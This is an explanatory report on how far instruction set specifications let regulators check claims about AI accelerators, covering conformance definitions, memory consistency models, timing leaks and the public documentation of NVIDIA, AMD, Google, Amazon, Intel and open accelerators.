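# What architecture-level specifications can verify about AI accelerators

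## What is an architecture-level specification, and what would a regulator check with it?

An architecture-level specification, usually an instruction set architecture (ISA), lists the instructions a computer chip accepts and defines the effect of each one on the registers and memory that a program can read. It does not describe the layout of the circuits, and it usually does not cover their speed, their power draw or what they leak about the data they process.

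AI accelerators are chips used mainly for the matrix arithmetic in AI models, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) in data centres and Google's TPUs. The United States already restricts who may buy the most powerful ones, and several groups have proposed international agreements that would limit what owners do with them. Enforcing such rules means checking claims about chips, often made by people with a reason to distort them. A regulator could check these claims against a specification, but this can settle only claims about things the specification covers.

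### One architecture, many machines

IBM wanted all six models of System/360, its new computer line of 1964, to run the same machine-language programs, although the fastest would be about fifty times as fast as the slowest. Its designers therefore had to separate what a programmer relies on from what an engineer builds. *Architecture of the IBM System/360* (Amdahl, Blaauw and Brooks, 1964) defined architecture as "the attributes of a system as seen by the programmer", as distinct from the data flow, logic design and physical implementation. The models shared an architecture but differed greatly in hardware. The smallest handled data 8 bits at a time and the largest 64, and some kept the programmer's registers in magnetic-core arrays while others used transistor circuits.

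The promise of compatibility was that a valid program written for one configuration would run on any other with at least the storage, input/output devices and optional features it needed, provided that its logic did not depend implicitly on how long anything took. A program could wait for a timer, because that dependence was explicit, but it could not rely on an addition taking a certain number of microseconds. Programs that broke the manual's rules might give different results on different models. The architecture deliberately excluded speed from the start, because specifying it would have defeated the point of having six models.

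IBM's architecture remained in use after its original machines were replaced. Amdahl Corporation, a competitor, sold its own computers that used the architecture, and programs from 1964 could still run on IBM's much later Z9 and Z10 processors, according to the University of Auckland.

Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, puts the distinction in mathematical form. Let $\sigma$ be the architectural state, meaning the contents of the registers and memory that software can see, including the program itself. The ISA is a function that takes $\sigma$ to the next state, $\mathrm{ISA}(\sigma)$, one step per instruction. The microarchitecture, the internal design of one particular chip, is also a function, but it works on a larger state that adds caches, predictors and the like, and it moves one step per clock cycle. A design complies with the ISA if two conditions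 hold:

- In the cycles where an instruction finishes, the visible part of the state runs through $\sigma$, $\mathrm{ISA}(\sigma)$, $\mathrm{ISA}(\mathrm{ISA}(\sigma))$ and so on.
- In all other cycles, the visible part does not change.

Neither condition depends on the number of cycles. In Reineke's toy processor, a division takes one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1 and 32 cycles otherwise. A chip that spent 32 cycles on every division would also comply. The definition covers simple processors that finish at most one instruction per cycle, in order. A GPU runs many threads at once, so specifying what it must conform to takes more work, but the boundary between visible and hidden state is the same.

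Some accelerators do not fetch their own instructions, and a processor controls them by writing values to particular memory addresses. *Instruction-Level Abstraction (ILA)* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposes treating each such command as an instruction and specifying its effect on visible state. Its example is an encryption accelerator with eight commands, where storing the value 1 at one address starts the encryption. The 1964 idea of an architecture-level specification can therefore apply to chips that have no instruction set in the ordinary sense, if somebody writes the commands down.

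### From a line of Python to silicon

Suppose a researcher multiplies two matrices in PyTorch, a widely used open-source AI framework, by writing `C = A @ B`. This line doesn't specify a chip. PyTorch then either calls a ready-made routine, typically from NVIDIA's closed-source library cuBLAS, or passes the job to a compiler such as OpenAI's Triton. The compiler divides the matrices into small tiles and generates PTX code.

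PTX is an unusual specification because it describes an abstract processor that nobody manufactures. NVIDIA's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* calls it a virtual machine ISA, or instruction set. NVIDIA's *Parallel Thread Execution ISA Version 9.0* lists stability across GPU generations as one of PTX's goals. The manual is public, and the online edition, *PTX ISA* (2026), had reached version 9.3 by May 2026.

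The PTX instructions that matter most for AI drive the tensor cores, which compute D = A × B + C one tile at a time. According to NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiply Accelerators*, an H100, a Hopper-generation data-centre GPU, delivers over 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second with tensor cores and roughly 200 trillion without them. The same guide uses one family of tensor core instructions for Hopper and a different one for its successor, Blackwell, so PTX seems to be least stable in the instructions AI depends on most.

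PTX must be translated into SASS, the machine instructions of one GPU generation, before a chip can run it. Either a program named ptxas does this, or the GPU driver does it when the application starts. SASS changes between generations. A binary for an RTX A4000 also runs on the later RTX 4000 Ada, but not on a Hopper GPU. An application that includes PTX avoids this problem because the driver can translate it for the new GPU. NVIDIA gives the example of software from 2018 running on a Blackwell GPU in 2025. The file that a company gives an auditor may therefore not contain the instructions that its chips executed.

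NVIDIA's *CUDA Binary Utilities* (2026) prints a small program that adds two lists of numbers in both PTX and SASS. The PTX version has 19 instructions and the SASS version has 17, not counting the padding at the end. The addition itself barely changes (`add.f32` becomes `FADD`), while the translator folds one multiplication and three additions that compute addresses into three combined instructions. A reader can match these two versions line by line. Matrix instructions are harder to match because the public description of SASS is a table with a few words per entry. Four separate Blackwell instructions, UTCHMMA, UTCIMMA, UTCOMMA and UTCQMMA, share the description "Uniform Matrix Multiply and Accumulate". A reader can guess from neighbouring entries that the letters that differ stand for number formats, but the table doesn't describe how the hardware rounds or in what order it adds. Mesa's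 *External Hardware Documentation and Resources*, a page for developers of open-source graphics drivers, recommends the PTX manual for hints about what the hardware instructions do.

The microarchitecture is the level below SASS, and below that is the register-transfer level (RTL), which describes the circuit cycle by cycle. Engineers use the RTL to produce the layout that a factory prints in silicon. Commercial microarchitectures are typically closed, as Reineke notes, so outsiders cannot analyse them formally.

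| Layer | What it holds of the multiplication | Who writes it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI framework | The line of Python and the code that picks a routine | PyTorch's developers | Anyone |
| Compiler or library | The division into tiles | OpenAI (Triton), NVIDIA (cuBLAS) | Anyone for Triton; NVIDIA for the source of cuBLAS |
| PTX | Virtual instructions for each tile | NVIDIA specifies the language | Anyone |
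| SASS | Machine instructions for one GPU generation | NVIDIA | Anyone for names and short descriptions; NVIDIA for the rest |
| Microarchitecture | Pipelines, caches, clocks | NVIDIA | NVIDIA, apart from what it publishes or outsiders measure |
| RTL | The contents of every register in every cycle | NVIDIA and its suppliers | NVIDIA and partners under confidentiality |
| Silicon | The circuit itself | No description; a foundry makes it from the layout | Whoever owns the chip and a good microscope |

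Compilers other than Triton can also generate PTX. LLVM, an open-source compiler project, publishes documentation for the part of its code that does this. The upper half of the table is therefore fairly open, but the openness ends roughly where the table reaches the real machine.

### Three documents that people call "the spec"

A regulator who asks a chip maker for "the specification" could receive the ISA, the datasheet or the design files. The datasheet is a short document for buyers that lists the chip's peak speed, memory bandwidth and rated power. The design files, meaning the RTL and the layout, count as a specification because a factory works from them.

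An architecture-level specification defines the results a chip must produce, while a datasheet gives its speed and power draw. The System/360 models shared one architecture but ran at six different speeds, so nobody could have worked out a model's speed from the architecture. A chip could also reach the peak rate and power rating on its datasheet and still get its multiplications wrong. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from NVIDIA's datasheet for an H100 server to estimate that a facility with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, or a kilowatt per chip. Datasheet figures are useful for this kind of estimate, which an inspector can check against an electricity bill.

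Design files contain far more than either, but Huang and colleagues argue against treating them as the specification. RTL exposes cycle-by-cycle behaviour that software should not rely on, and it is so detailed that formal analysis does not scale. Treating the design as the specification would also make it correct by definition, bugs included, and leave nothing to check it against.

### The claims that a regulator might want checked

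Compute governance is the idea of overseeing AI development through its hardware. Chips suit the purpose because they are physical objects from a concentrated industry: TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit organisation, compared eight proposals for international agreements or their verification. They split enforcement into keeping monitored facilities within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden facilities. No instruction manual will help anyone find a hidden building. For the chips that inspectors can reach, though, the rules come down to a handful of claims:

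- How capable the chip is. Some proposals cap operations per second, and US export rules also use a figure that combines a chip's peak rate with the length of the numbers it handles.
- Which chip it is, and where. A registry works only if each entry matches one physical object. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to an owning company, but knowing the owner does not always give the location.
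- How much computation it did. Four of the eight proposals set a ceiling on training a model, between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup> operations. At its peak rate one H100 would need over 300 years for 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and 10,000 of them about 12 days. Real training runs fall short of the peak, so the datasheet gives a bound and not a count.
- What it computed. Training a new model and answering customers' questions may occupy the same chips. One proposed check is to rerun part of a declared workload and compare results, which works only if the inspector knows how closely two correct runs should agree.
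- That it leaks nothing. A company that accepts monitoring will want to know that neither the monitor nor another customer on the same machine can infer its secrets from timing or power.
- That it hides nothing. An undocumented instruction or a secret off-switch could sit in a chip that passes every test of its documented behaviour. Several proposals would add off-switches deliberately, which is unlikely to calm foreign buyers who already suspect one.

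An ISA, as IBM defined it, clearly covers only the claim about what a chip computed. The other claims need an addition to the specification, a different document, or another kind of evidence.

### Specifying, verifying, testing, attesting

Policy papers tend to use "verify" for all the work of backing up such claims, but engineers distinguish four activities, each involving a different object.

A specification defines what counts as correct for a chip, and is written before anyone checks a given chip against it. The maker of a commercial accelerator writes the specification and decides how much of it to publish.

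Verifying a design means showing, by proof or by a systematic search through its possible states, that the RTL conforms to the specification. Huang and colleagues applied this to Rocket, a processor core for the open RISC-V instruction set, and found a bug. This was possible because Rocket's design files are open. Such verification covers only the design, so it would not detect a factory defect or a change that someone secretly makes between the RTL and the finished chip.

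Testing a chip means running programs on the physical chip and comparing the results with the specification. Anyone with a chip and a sufficiently exact specification can do this, but tests cover only a sample of the possible inputs. A single multiply-and-add on three 32-bit numbers has 2<sup>96</sup> possible inputs, and trying them all at a thousand trillion per second would take about 2.5 million years. A tensor core has far more possible inputs because it takes in whole tiles of numbers at once. Tests are good at catching accidental errors, but they are very unlikely to find a hidden function that a designer has set to trigger on one secret input.

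A chip attests by signing a statement of its identity and loaded firmware with a secret key stored inside it. If the key is secure, a regulator learns which chip answered and which software it started with. The signature is not evidence that the chip's multiplier works correctly. The maker usually vouches for the key too, so someone who distrusts the maker gains little from the signature alone.

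## What does the specification fix, and what does it leave open?

Testing a chip against its specification requires a definition of conformance, a rule for deciding whether the two agree. Writing Reineke's two compliance conditions in symbols makes it easy to see which facts about a chip never affect whether it complies.

### Conformance in symbols

Reineke treats the architecture as a state machine that steps once per instruction, and the microarchitecture as one that steps once per clock cycle. The architectural state $\sigma$ includes the program and the program counter (the address of the next instruction), so the starting state determines the whole run.

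The chip's full state is a pair $s = (\sigma, \mu)$, where $\sigma$ is the part software can read and $\mu$ is the part it can't. Let $s_i$ be the state after $i$ cycles and $\mathrm{vis}(s_i)$ its visible part.

An instruction retires when its effects become visible. Let $\varphi(s_i)$ be true in the cycles where this happens and false in the others. The chip conforms if two conditions hold from every starting state $s_0 = (\sigma_0, \mu_0)$:

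$$\big(\mathrm{vis}(s_i)\ \text{for each } i \text{ with } \varphi(s_i)\big) \;=\; \big(\sigma_0,\ \mathrm{ISA}(\sigma_0),\ \mathrm{ISA}(\mathrm{ISA}(\sigma_0)),\ \dots\big)$$

$$\mathrm{vis}(s_i) = \mathrm{vis}(s_{i-1}) \quad \text{whenever } \varphi(s_i) \text{ is false}$$

Without the second line, a chip could still conform if it copied a password into a readable register for ten cycles and restored the old value before the next instruction retired. Both lines must hold for every $\mu_0$ and every $\sigma_0$, so a chip that divides correctly only when its cache is empty does not conform.

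A chip that freezes fails, because its sequence stops while the sequence on the right of the first line continues. The specification sets no deadline, so a chip can take any finite time over each division and still pass. RISC-V's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of that instruction set's manual, likewise requires each hardware thread to make "eventual forward progress" but sets no deadline.

### Two chips that pass the same test

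Chip A, Reineke's toy processor, has two instructions. `li` loads a constant into a register, and `div` divides one register by another and stores the result in a third. The chip has two stages. The first fetches and decodes an instruction in one cycle, and the second executes it while the first fetches the next one. Executing `li` takes one cycle. A division takes 32 cycles, during which the first stage waits, but a shortcut reduces this to one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. Chip B, from a competitor, is identical except that it lacks the shortcut.

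| Instruction | Visible result | Chip A finishes in | Chip B finishes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| `li R1, 42` | R1 = 42 | cycle 2 | cycle 2 |
| `li R2, 1` | R2 = 1 | cycle 3 | cycle 3 |
| `div R3, R1, R2` | R3 = 42 | cycle 4 | cycle 35 |

Chip B takes almost nine times as long to run this program. Both chips conform, because the definition doesn't use the last two columns. An inspector who compared only registers and memory after each instruction could not tell the chips apart, no matter how many tests they ran. An export official would probably worry more about a chip that is much faster than its documentation states, and a conformance check would miss that too.

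The shortcut in chip A could still violate the specification by returning a wrong number. The obvious case to check is a divisor of 0. Since $\mathrm{ISA}$ is a function, it must give one definite result even for that input, and a complete manual would have to state the result. Reineke's short description of `div` does not state it.

### What manuals leave to the chip maker

Real manuals often allow more than one next step, and then a function no longer describes them. Conformance becomes what computer scientists call refinement. As Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026), in *Granite*, put it, every behaviour of the implementation must be a possible behaviour of the specification. If $\mathrm{Spec}(p)$ is the set of results that the manual permits for a program $p$, and $\mathrm{Chip}(p)$ is the set that the chip can produce, the requirement is

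$$\mathrm{Chip}(p) \subseteq \mathrm{Spec}(p) \quad \text{for every program } p.$$

In the toy architecture, $\mathrm{Spec}(p)$ always has exactly one member. Manuals enlarge this set in several ways, and how much a checker can still conclude depends on which one.

The mildest kind is implementation-defined behaviour, where the maker picks an option and should document it. For example, a GPU runs its threads in groups called warps, and NVIDIA's *PTX ISA, Release 8.8* defines the number of threads per warp as a constant that depends on the target GPU. It has been 32 on every NVIDIA GPU so far. A checker can look up the value for a given chip and test whether the chip matches it. A choice in RISC-V is more troublesome. According to RISC-V's published change log, the specification now allows an error that the program can see when it tries to load a four-byte number from an address that is not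 a multiple of four. The same program can therefore finish on one conforming machine and stop on another.

A specification leaves unspecified behaviour open on purpose, and the maker does not have to document how its chip behaves in those cases. RISC-V defines UNSPECIFIED as a behaviour or value that is "intentionally unconstrained". NVIDIA's PTX has an example in texture memory, which GPUs read through a special cache. If a GPU program writes to a location there and reads it back in the same run, the read "returns undefined data". A checker can conclude nothing from the result because it may be any value, but the rest of the manual still applies to the program.

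When behaviour is undefined, the rest of the manual stops applying too. The PTX instruction `elect.sync` picks one leader from a listed set of threads, and according to LLVM its behaviour is undefined if the thread that executes it is not on the list. On the usual reading of "undefined", a GPU that then froze or overwrote its memory would still conform to the specification. For threads on the list, the same list always produces the same leader, but LLVM's description does not specify which thread that is.

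Last, the manual does not assign every bit pattern to an instruction. RISC-V has standard encodings, encodings reserved for future standard instructions, and custom encodings that vendors may use as they like. The base 32-bit instruction set occupies less than an eighth of the available patterns. Under RISC-V, an undefined pattern "may cause a fatal trap", meaning that it may stop the program but does not have to. An inspector who found an undocumented instruction among the custom encodings of a RISC-V chip would have good reason to ask about it, but could not call it a violation of the standard.

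Programmers often depend on behaviour that the manual never guaranteed. Before NVIDIA's Volta generation, the 32 threads of a warp shared one program counter, and some developers wrote code that relied on the threads executing in lockstep. Volta gave each thread its own program counter. NVIDIA advises developers to revisit such code, because the threads that take part in an operation may not be the ones the developer intended.

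### Several right answers to one program

Most of what a GPU's specification leaves open concerns threads that share memory. Suppose two memory locations, `data` and `flag`, both start at 0. Thread 1 writes 42 to `data` and then 1 to `flag`, to signal that the data is ready. Thread 2 reads `flag` and then `data`. On many chips, thread 2 may read 1 from `flag` and still read 0 from `data`, because the two writes can reach other threads out of program order, and the two reads can also happen out of order.

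A memory consistency model specifies which of these results are legal. *A Formal Analysis of the NVIDIA PTX Memory Consistency Model* (Lustig, Sahasrabuddhe and Giroux, 2019) defines it as a set of rules for "the values that loads can legally return". The PTX rules allow the odd result (flag 1, data 0) for ordinary reads and writes. The programmer can exclude it by marking the write to `flag` as a release and the read of `flag` as an acquire. If thread 2 then reads `flag` as 1, it also sees everything that thread 1 wrote before the release.

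Unlike on ordinary processors, each release or acquire in PTX specifies a scope, which is a set of threads: one block of threads, one GPU, or the whole system. The pair takes effect only if each operation's scope includes the thread performing the other, a condition that Lustig and colleagues call being "morally strong". If the two threads belong to different blocks on one GPU, `st.release.gpu` and `ld.acquire.gpu` meet the condition, so the odd result is a fault in the chip. The block-level versions, `st.release.cta` and `ld.acquire.cta`, do not meet it, so the same result is legal and the mistake is in the program.

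Lustig and colleagues turned NVIDIA's English text into axioms and defined a translation from C++ synchronisation operations to PTX. They searched for counterexamples with the modelling tool Alloy, then used the proof assistant Coq to prove that the translation is correct for programs of any size. The proof covers every GPU that obeys the PTX model, but it doesn't show whether a particular GPU does. Lustig and colleagues list testing on real hardware as a separate step.

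*Mixed-Proxy Extensions for the NVIDIA PTX Memory Consistency Model* (Lustig, Cooksey and Giroux, 2022) describes a later addition to the model, in PTX version 7.5, that attaches a tag, called a proxy, to every memory operation. The tag records which route the operation takes, so the axioms can also cover specialised caches that don't stay in agreement with the rest of memory.

Designers also have to decide what happens to programs with data races, in which two threads access the same location without synchronising and at least one of them writes. PTX does not require programs to avoid races, so a racy PTX program still has a definite set of legal results. Tile IR is a newer NVIDIA virtual instruction set for programs that work on whole tiles of numbers, and its *Memory Model* states, "Programs with data races have undefined behaviour." A checker who sees a bizarre result from a racy program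 can therefore compare it with the rules if the program is in PTX, but has no rules to compare it with if the program is in Tile IR.

The rule that values must not appear out of thin air has been hard to state exactly. Suppose thread 1 copies `x` into `y` while thread 2 copies `y` into `x`, and both variables start at 0. If both threads read 42, each read would justify the other, although nothing in the program produces a 42. The PTX model has an axiom against such results, but Lustig and colleagues describe the general problem as still open. For Tile IR, NVIDIA offers only an informal assurance that such values will not appear, because a formal axiom would block useful compiler optimisations.

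### Which guarantees reach every conforming chip

If every result in $\mathrm{Spec}(p)$ has a property that can be judged from a single visible execution, then every result in $\mathrm{Chip}(p)$ has it too, because $\mathrm{Chip}(p)$ is a subset of $\mathrm{Spec}(p)$. For example, if an inspector shows from the PTX rules that a correctly synchronised program never reads flag 1 and data 0, this holds for every conforming GPU, including ones that NVIDIA has not designed yet.

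A result that the manual permits may never occur on a given chip. RISC-V chips must at least follow a weak default memory model, but a maker may choose a stricter one, Total Store Ordering, which rules out some results that the default allows. So if a chip never shows a permitted result, that is little evidence for or against its conformance.

Two conforming chips are guaranteed to produce the same result for a program $p$ only if $\mathrm{Spec}(p)$ has a single member. So if a declared workload is checked by rerunning part of it, as has been proposed, the rerun can differ from the original even when the declaration is honest. This can happen wherever the manual leaves a choice, including how matrix instructions round.

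Secrecy fails for a related reason, which is that nobody can see it in a single execution. A program keeps a secret from an observer if the observer would see the same thing whatever the secret was. In symbols, with $\mathrm{Obs}$ for what the observer sees,

$$\mathrm{Obs}(\sigma) = \mathrm{Obs}(\sigma') \quad \text{for all } \sigma, \sigma' \text{ that differ only in secret data.}$$

A device can conform to a specification that seems secure and still leak a secret. Suppose a specification says that a device stores one secret bit and prints either 0 or 1, with the choice left open. This seems safe because both outputs are possible for either value of the secret. But a device that always prints the secret bit also conforms, since the specification permits each output. Security researchers call this the refinement paradox, and Jeremy Jacob and John McLean studied it decades ago. Lau and colleagues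 describe a version that could occur in a real processor. An ISA often lets the chip decide after which instruction it will respond to an interrupt, a signal from outside such as a key press. A conforming chip could therefore leak a secret bit by responding at once if the bit is 1 and waiting if it is 0.

The paradox arises even without timing, but timing makes it worse. Suppose an attacker can't read chip A's registers but can see when instructions retire. Division by 0 takes one cycle and division by 42 takes 32, so the attacker can tell which of the two divisors was used. Chip B doesn't leak the divisor through timing. Both chips conform to the same ISA, so conforming to it doesn't prevent this leak.

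HACL*, a cryptographic library with formal proofs of its security, relies on integer multiplication taking constant time. Lau and colleagues note that multiplication time varies on some Arm and older Intel-compatible platforms.

The Spectre attacks exploited the same gap on a much larger scale. A modern processor predicts which way a program will branch and continues before the outcome is known. If the prediction was wrong, it restores the registers and memory but not all of the hidden state. *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a program that checks whether an index lies within an array before reading from it. The processor predicts that the check will pass, reads a secret from beyond the end of the array, and uses the secret to choose which part of a second array to load. When the prediction proves wrong, the processor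 undoes the visible effects, but the loaded part stays in the cache. An attacker can time later reads to find out which part was loaded, and work out the secret from that. According to Guarnieri and colleagues, the problem affects all modern general-purpose processors. It can occur even when a processor complies with its ISA, so they propose adding a leakage contract.

Timing and energy are simpler than secrecy because the visible state includes neither. RISC-V's manual defines a kind of event that a program cannot notice, such as software emulating a missing instruction, and adds in parentheses that "we ignore timing effects in these definitions". PTX treats speed similarly. When threads of a warp take different branches, the warp executes each path in turn, which takes longer, but NVIDIA tells programmers that they can essentially ignore this behavior for correctness.

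PTX programs can read a cycle count from registers such as `%clock` and store it in memory, where it becomes part of the visible state. How far the counter advances during a multiplication still depends on the GPU, so the same program can store different counts on two conforming GPUs. Energy is harder to account for than time. Reineke's model of the chip takes one step per cycle, so one can count cycles in it, but neither of his state machines has a variable for energy.

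### Why manuals leave so much open, and what it costs a verifier

Chip designers want this freedom because they use it to make chips faster. RISC-V's designers tried to remove any dependence on features such as the size of a cache line, partly for simplicity and partly to allow "maximum flexibility for alternative microarchitectures". Lustig and colleagues made the PTX memory model as weak as they could while keeping it usable for programmers, for the same reason. This freedom can make programming harder, as it does with scopes. Academic researchers had proposed hardware that would track scopes automatically, giving programmers a simpler model with no loss of speed. Lustig and colleagues rejected the proposal because it needed extra hardware that they "can't/won't commit to".

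Leaving results open also makes verification harder. A verifier can check a chip by comparing two numbers if the manual permits only one result, but must work out the whole set of permitted results if there are many. Heljanko (2025) presented a tool that does this for GPU programs. It unrolls their loops and builds a logical formula that has a solution exactly when some execution that the specification permits breaks a condition the user has stated. This is practical for short pieces of synchronisation code but not for a training run on thousands of chips, where an inspector would have to pick out parts for which the specification permits only one answer.

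An inspector who receives correct results over a network also can't conclude from them that they came from a particular chip, or even from a RISC-V chip. Under the RISC-V specification, software can legitimately run on emulators such as Spike and QEMU, which are programs that imitate a RISC-V processor on an ordinary PC.

RISC-V expressly allows extensions, platform standards and a chip's own documentation to narrow what the base manual leaves UNSPECIFIED. A regulator could likewise require a supplement that closes particular gaps for the chips it wants to check. Designers would lose some freedom with each gap closed, and chips already in data centres might not comply.

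## Do AI accelerators have specifications precise enough to check against?

A chip can be tested against a specification only if the specification describes the instructions the chip executes, precisely enough for a tester to work out the right answer in advance. Of the commercial accelerators compared here, Intel's AMX has the public specification that comes closest to meeting both conditions, and AMD's GPUs are close behind. NVIDIA documents the instructions of a virtual machine in detail, but describes each instruction its GPUs execute in only a few words. Google and Amazon mostly keep their machine instructions private. Gemmini, from Berkeley, and VTA, from the open-source compiler project TVM, are open down to the RTL, so researchers use them to try out better kinds of specification.

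### What the makers publish

NVIDIA's PTX manual is long and fairly exact, but an inspector can't use it to look up what is in a compiled program. PTX is a virtual instruction set, so its instructions don't need binary codes, and NVIDIA describes ptxas, which translates PTX into machine code, as behaving more like a compiler than a traditional assembler. NVIDIA's SASS listing describes hardware instructions, but only in a few words each, which isn't enough to predict their results. The listing may also be incomplete, since Mesa describes it as covering "most hardware instructions".

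AMD's closest equivalent to a full SASS manual is its *CDNA4 Instruction Set Architecture Reference Guide* (2025), which covers one generation of its data-centre GPUs. AMD (2024) published a similar guide for the MI300. Both are intended for people who write compilers, operating systems and device drivers, and who therefore need the real instructions. Each guide opens with a licence agreement that readers must accept to use the document, so an auditor may need a legal review before its engineers can start.

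AMD also provides XML files for the CDNA 1 to CDNA 4 generations. With AMD's decoder library, which uses these files, an inspector could take a whole compiled GPU program and list each instruction with its encoding and operands. But the files explain what each instruction does only in text for human readers, so somebody must turn that text into code before a computer can predict an instruction's result.

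In 2025, *TAIDL*, by Jain, Frigo and colleagues, compared the documentation available for other commercial accelerators. It describes the ISAs of Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as well documented but proprietary. Google and Amazon instead publish languages for writing small low-level programs, Pallas and NKI respectively, which play roughly the role that PTX plays for NVIDIA. The first TPU is an exception, because a published paper gives enough detail for Jain and colleagues to model its instructions. Intel's AMX extends the ordinary x86 instruction set, and Intel defines its effects in C-like pseudocode.

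| Accelerator | Public description | Form | Covers the instructions executed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GPUs: PTX | Full manual | Prose and pseudocode | No, software translates PTX first |
| NVIDIA GPUs: SASS | List of names | A few words per instruction | Yes, but barely |
| AMD data-centre GPUs | CDNA manuals and XML files | Prose; machine-readable encodings and operands | Yes |
| Google TPU | Pallas; a paper on the first TPU | Programming language; prose | Only for the first TPU |
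| AWS Trainium | NKI | Programming language with a simulator | No |
| Intel AMX | Instruction definitions | Pseudocode, plus an emulator | Yes |
| Gemmini | Manual, simulator and RTL | Prose and source code | Yes |
| VTA | Specification and RTL | Prose and source code | Yes |

The table omits Huawei's Ascend chips because Jain and colleagues do not cover them. *TensorLift* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which makes a similar comparison, does not cover them either. Jain and colleagues call Gemmini's ISA well documented, but Gao and colleagues complain that its semantics are scattered across prose, RTL and a handwritten simulator. The prose may be enough for a programmer, but a tester has to know which of the three is authoritative when they differ.

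### What one accelerator instruction does

An ordinary processor instruction adds or divides a couple of numbers, or sometimes a short row of them. Intel's AMX instruction `tdpbusd` multiplies a matrix of 16 × 64 bytes by one of 64 × 16 bytes and adds the product to a third matrix, which takes 16,384 multiplications. Its definition must also state how the bytes are arranged in the registers, because a tester who loaded the second matrix row by row would get wrong answers from a correct chip. That matrix has 64 rows, but its register has only 16 rows of 64 bytes. The byte in row r and column 4c + k of the register is the entry in row 4r + k and column c of the matrix, where k runs from 0 to 3.

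On Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, the matrix size can be a parameter of the instruction, so a specification has to define a family of operations under one name.

A processor copies recently used data into its caches automatically, but most tensor accelerators instead have scratchpads, which are small, fast memories that the program must fill and empty itself. To multiply two matrices larger than 16 × 16 on Gemmini, a compiler sets the data layout with configuration instructions, copies tiles in with `mvin`, places one tile in the multiplier with `preload`, runs `compute_preloaded`, and copies results out with `mvout`. Scratchpads make verification a little easier because their contents are architectural state, unlike the hidden state in a cache, so a specification covers them and a test can check them.

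Many accelerators, including the encryption accelerator that Huang and colleagues used as their example, receive commands as writes to device addresses. The processor's ISA defines such a write as an ordinary store to memory. It doesn't specify that the store starts an encryption and overwrites a block of data elsewhere. Gemmini uses custom RISC-V instructions instead, but the RISC-V standard doesn't define those either, so both kinds of accelerator need their own specification.

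### Instruction-Level Abstraction

Instruction-Level Abstraction (2018) was an early attempt to write such specifications in a form that a proof tool can use. Huang and colleagues describe an accelerator by its visible state $S$, its inputs $W$ and four kinds of function. $V$ decides whether the inputs contain a command at all, $F$ extracts the command, $\delta_i$ decides whether it is command number $i$, and $N_i$ gives the new state:

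$$\text{if } V(S,W) \text{ and } \delta_i(F(S,W)), \text{ then } S' = N_i(S,W).$$

For the encryption accelerator, $V$ is true for any command in the device's address range, 0xFF00 to 0xFF10. The decode function for "start" is true only when the processor writes 1 to 0xFF00. The matching $N_i$ replaces the data in memory with its encrypted version.

A command like this takes many steps, and anyone using the framework to specify it must decide whether each step belongs to the specification or only to one implementation. Chip documents often mix the two. For example, according to Arm's user guide for its Cortex-M3 processor, an instruction that loads several registers reads memory in order of register number, but the Arm architecture doesn't require that order. A tester who worked from the user guide would reject conforming chips that read in a different order.

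Huang and colleagues also modelled a small machine-learning accelerator that can train a simple neural network and make predictions with it. Their model has 3 commands and 14 sub-steps in about 1,000 lines of Python, while the RTL has more than 10,000 lines. A commercial proof tool took just under seven hours to show that the RTL matched the model. Other results were weaker. For the Rocket processor's instructions, the tool searched only the first 40 cycles, which took 86 hours. For an image-blurring accelerator, the team treated the blur calculation as an unspecified function, so the proof covers data movement but not the arithmetic.

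### TAIDL, read line by line

An abstraction that works on single numbers becomes unwieldy when one instruction handles thousands of them. TAIDL, the language that Jain and colleagues presented in October 2025, takes whole matrices as its basic objects. Suppose an invented chip has an instruction called `tile_mac`, which multiplies two 16 × 16 tiles and adds the product to a running total. Its definition in TAIDL's style could be:

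```
[scratch] (1024) (16xi8);
[acc]     (256)  (16xi32);
ready = 0;

[tile_mac] (a, b, out)
  assert(ready == 1);
  %A:16x16xi8    <- $scratch[a:a+16];
  %B:16x16xi8    <- $scratch[b:b+16];
  %A32:16x16xi32 = convert(%A);
  %B32:16x16xi32 = convert(%B);
  %P:16x16xi32   = dot_general(%A32, %B32);
  %Old:16x16xi32 <- $acc[out:out+16];
  %New:16x16xi32 = add(%Old, %P);
  %New:16x16xi32 -> $acc[out:out+16];
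  ready = 0;
```

The first two lines declare the memories a program can use. The scratchpad has 1,024 rows of 16 signed bytes, and the accumulator has 256 rows of sixteen 32-bit integers. The third line declares a control register, `ready`, which another instruction would set to 1 after loading the data.

The line `[tile_mac] (a, b, out)` names the instruction and its three operands, which are row numbers. The `assert` line states a condition that the programmer must ensure. If `ready` is not 1, the instruction is invalid and its result is undefined. Jain and colleagues also use an assertion for the first TPU, whose queue holds four weight matrices. Their definition of the instruction that loads a matrix into the queue asserts that the queue is not full.

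The next two lines each read 16 rows from the scratchpad, giving the tiles A and B. The `convert` lines widen every entry from 8 to 32 bits before multiplication. The widening matters because a signed byte can't hold anything above 127, and 100 × 100 is 10,000. `dot_general` multiplies the tiles as matrices. The chip then reads the old total from the accumulator, adds the product, writes the new total to the same rows and resets `ready`.

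Anyone who knows the starting contents of the memories can compute the exact final contents. The operators come from XLA, Google's open-source compiler for machine learning, whose documentation covers details such as overflow and rounding. The example doesn't specify timing or energy use. It uses integers, whose total doesn't depend on the order of the additions, so exact results are easier to specify than in the floating-point arithmetic of tensor cores, where the order can change the total.

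The TAIDL software generates a test oracle from such a definition, a program that computes what the chip should output. The oracle is fast because XLA compiles it for CPUs or GPUs. With Gemmini configured for 1,024 × 1,024 tiles, the existing simulator, Spike, took over a minute for one matrix multiplication, while the oracle took 9 milliseconds on a CPU and 4 on a GPU.

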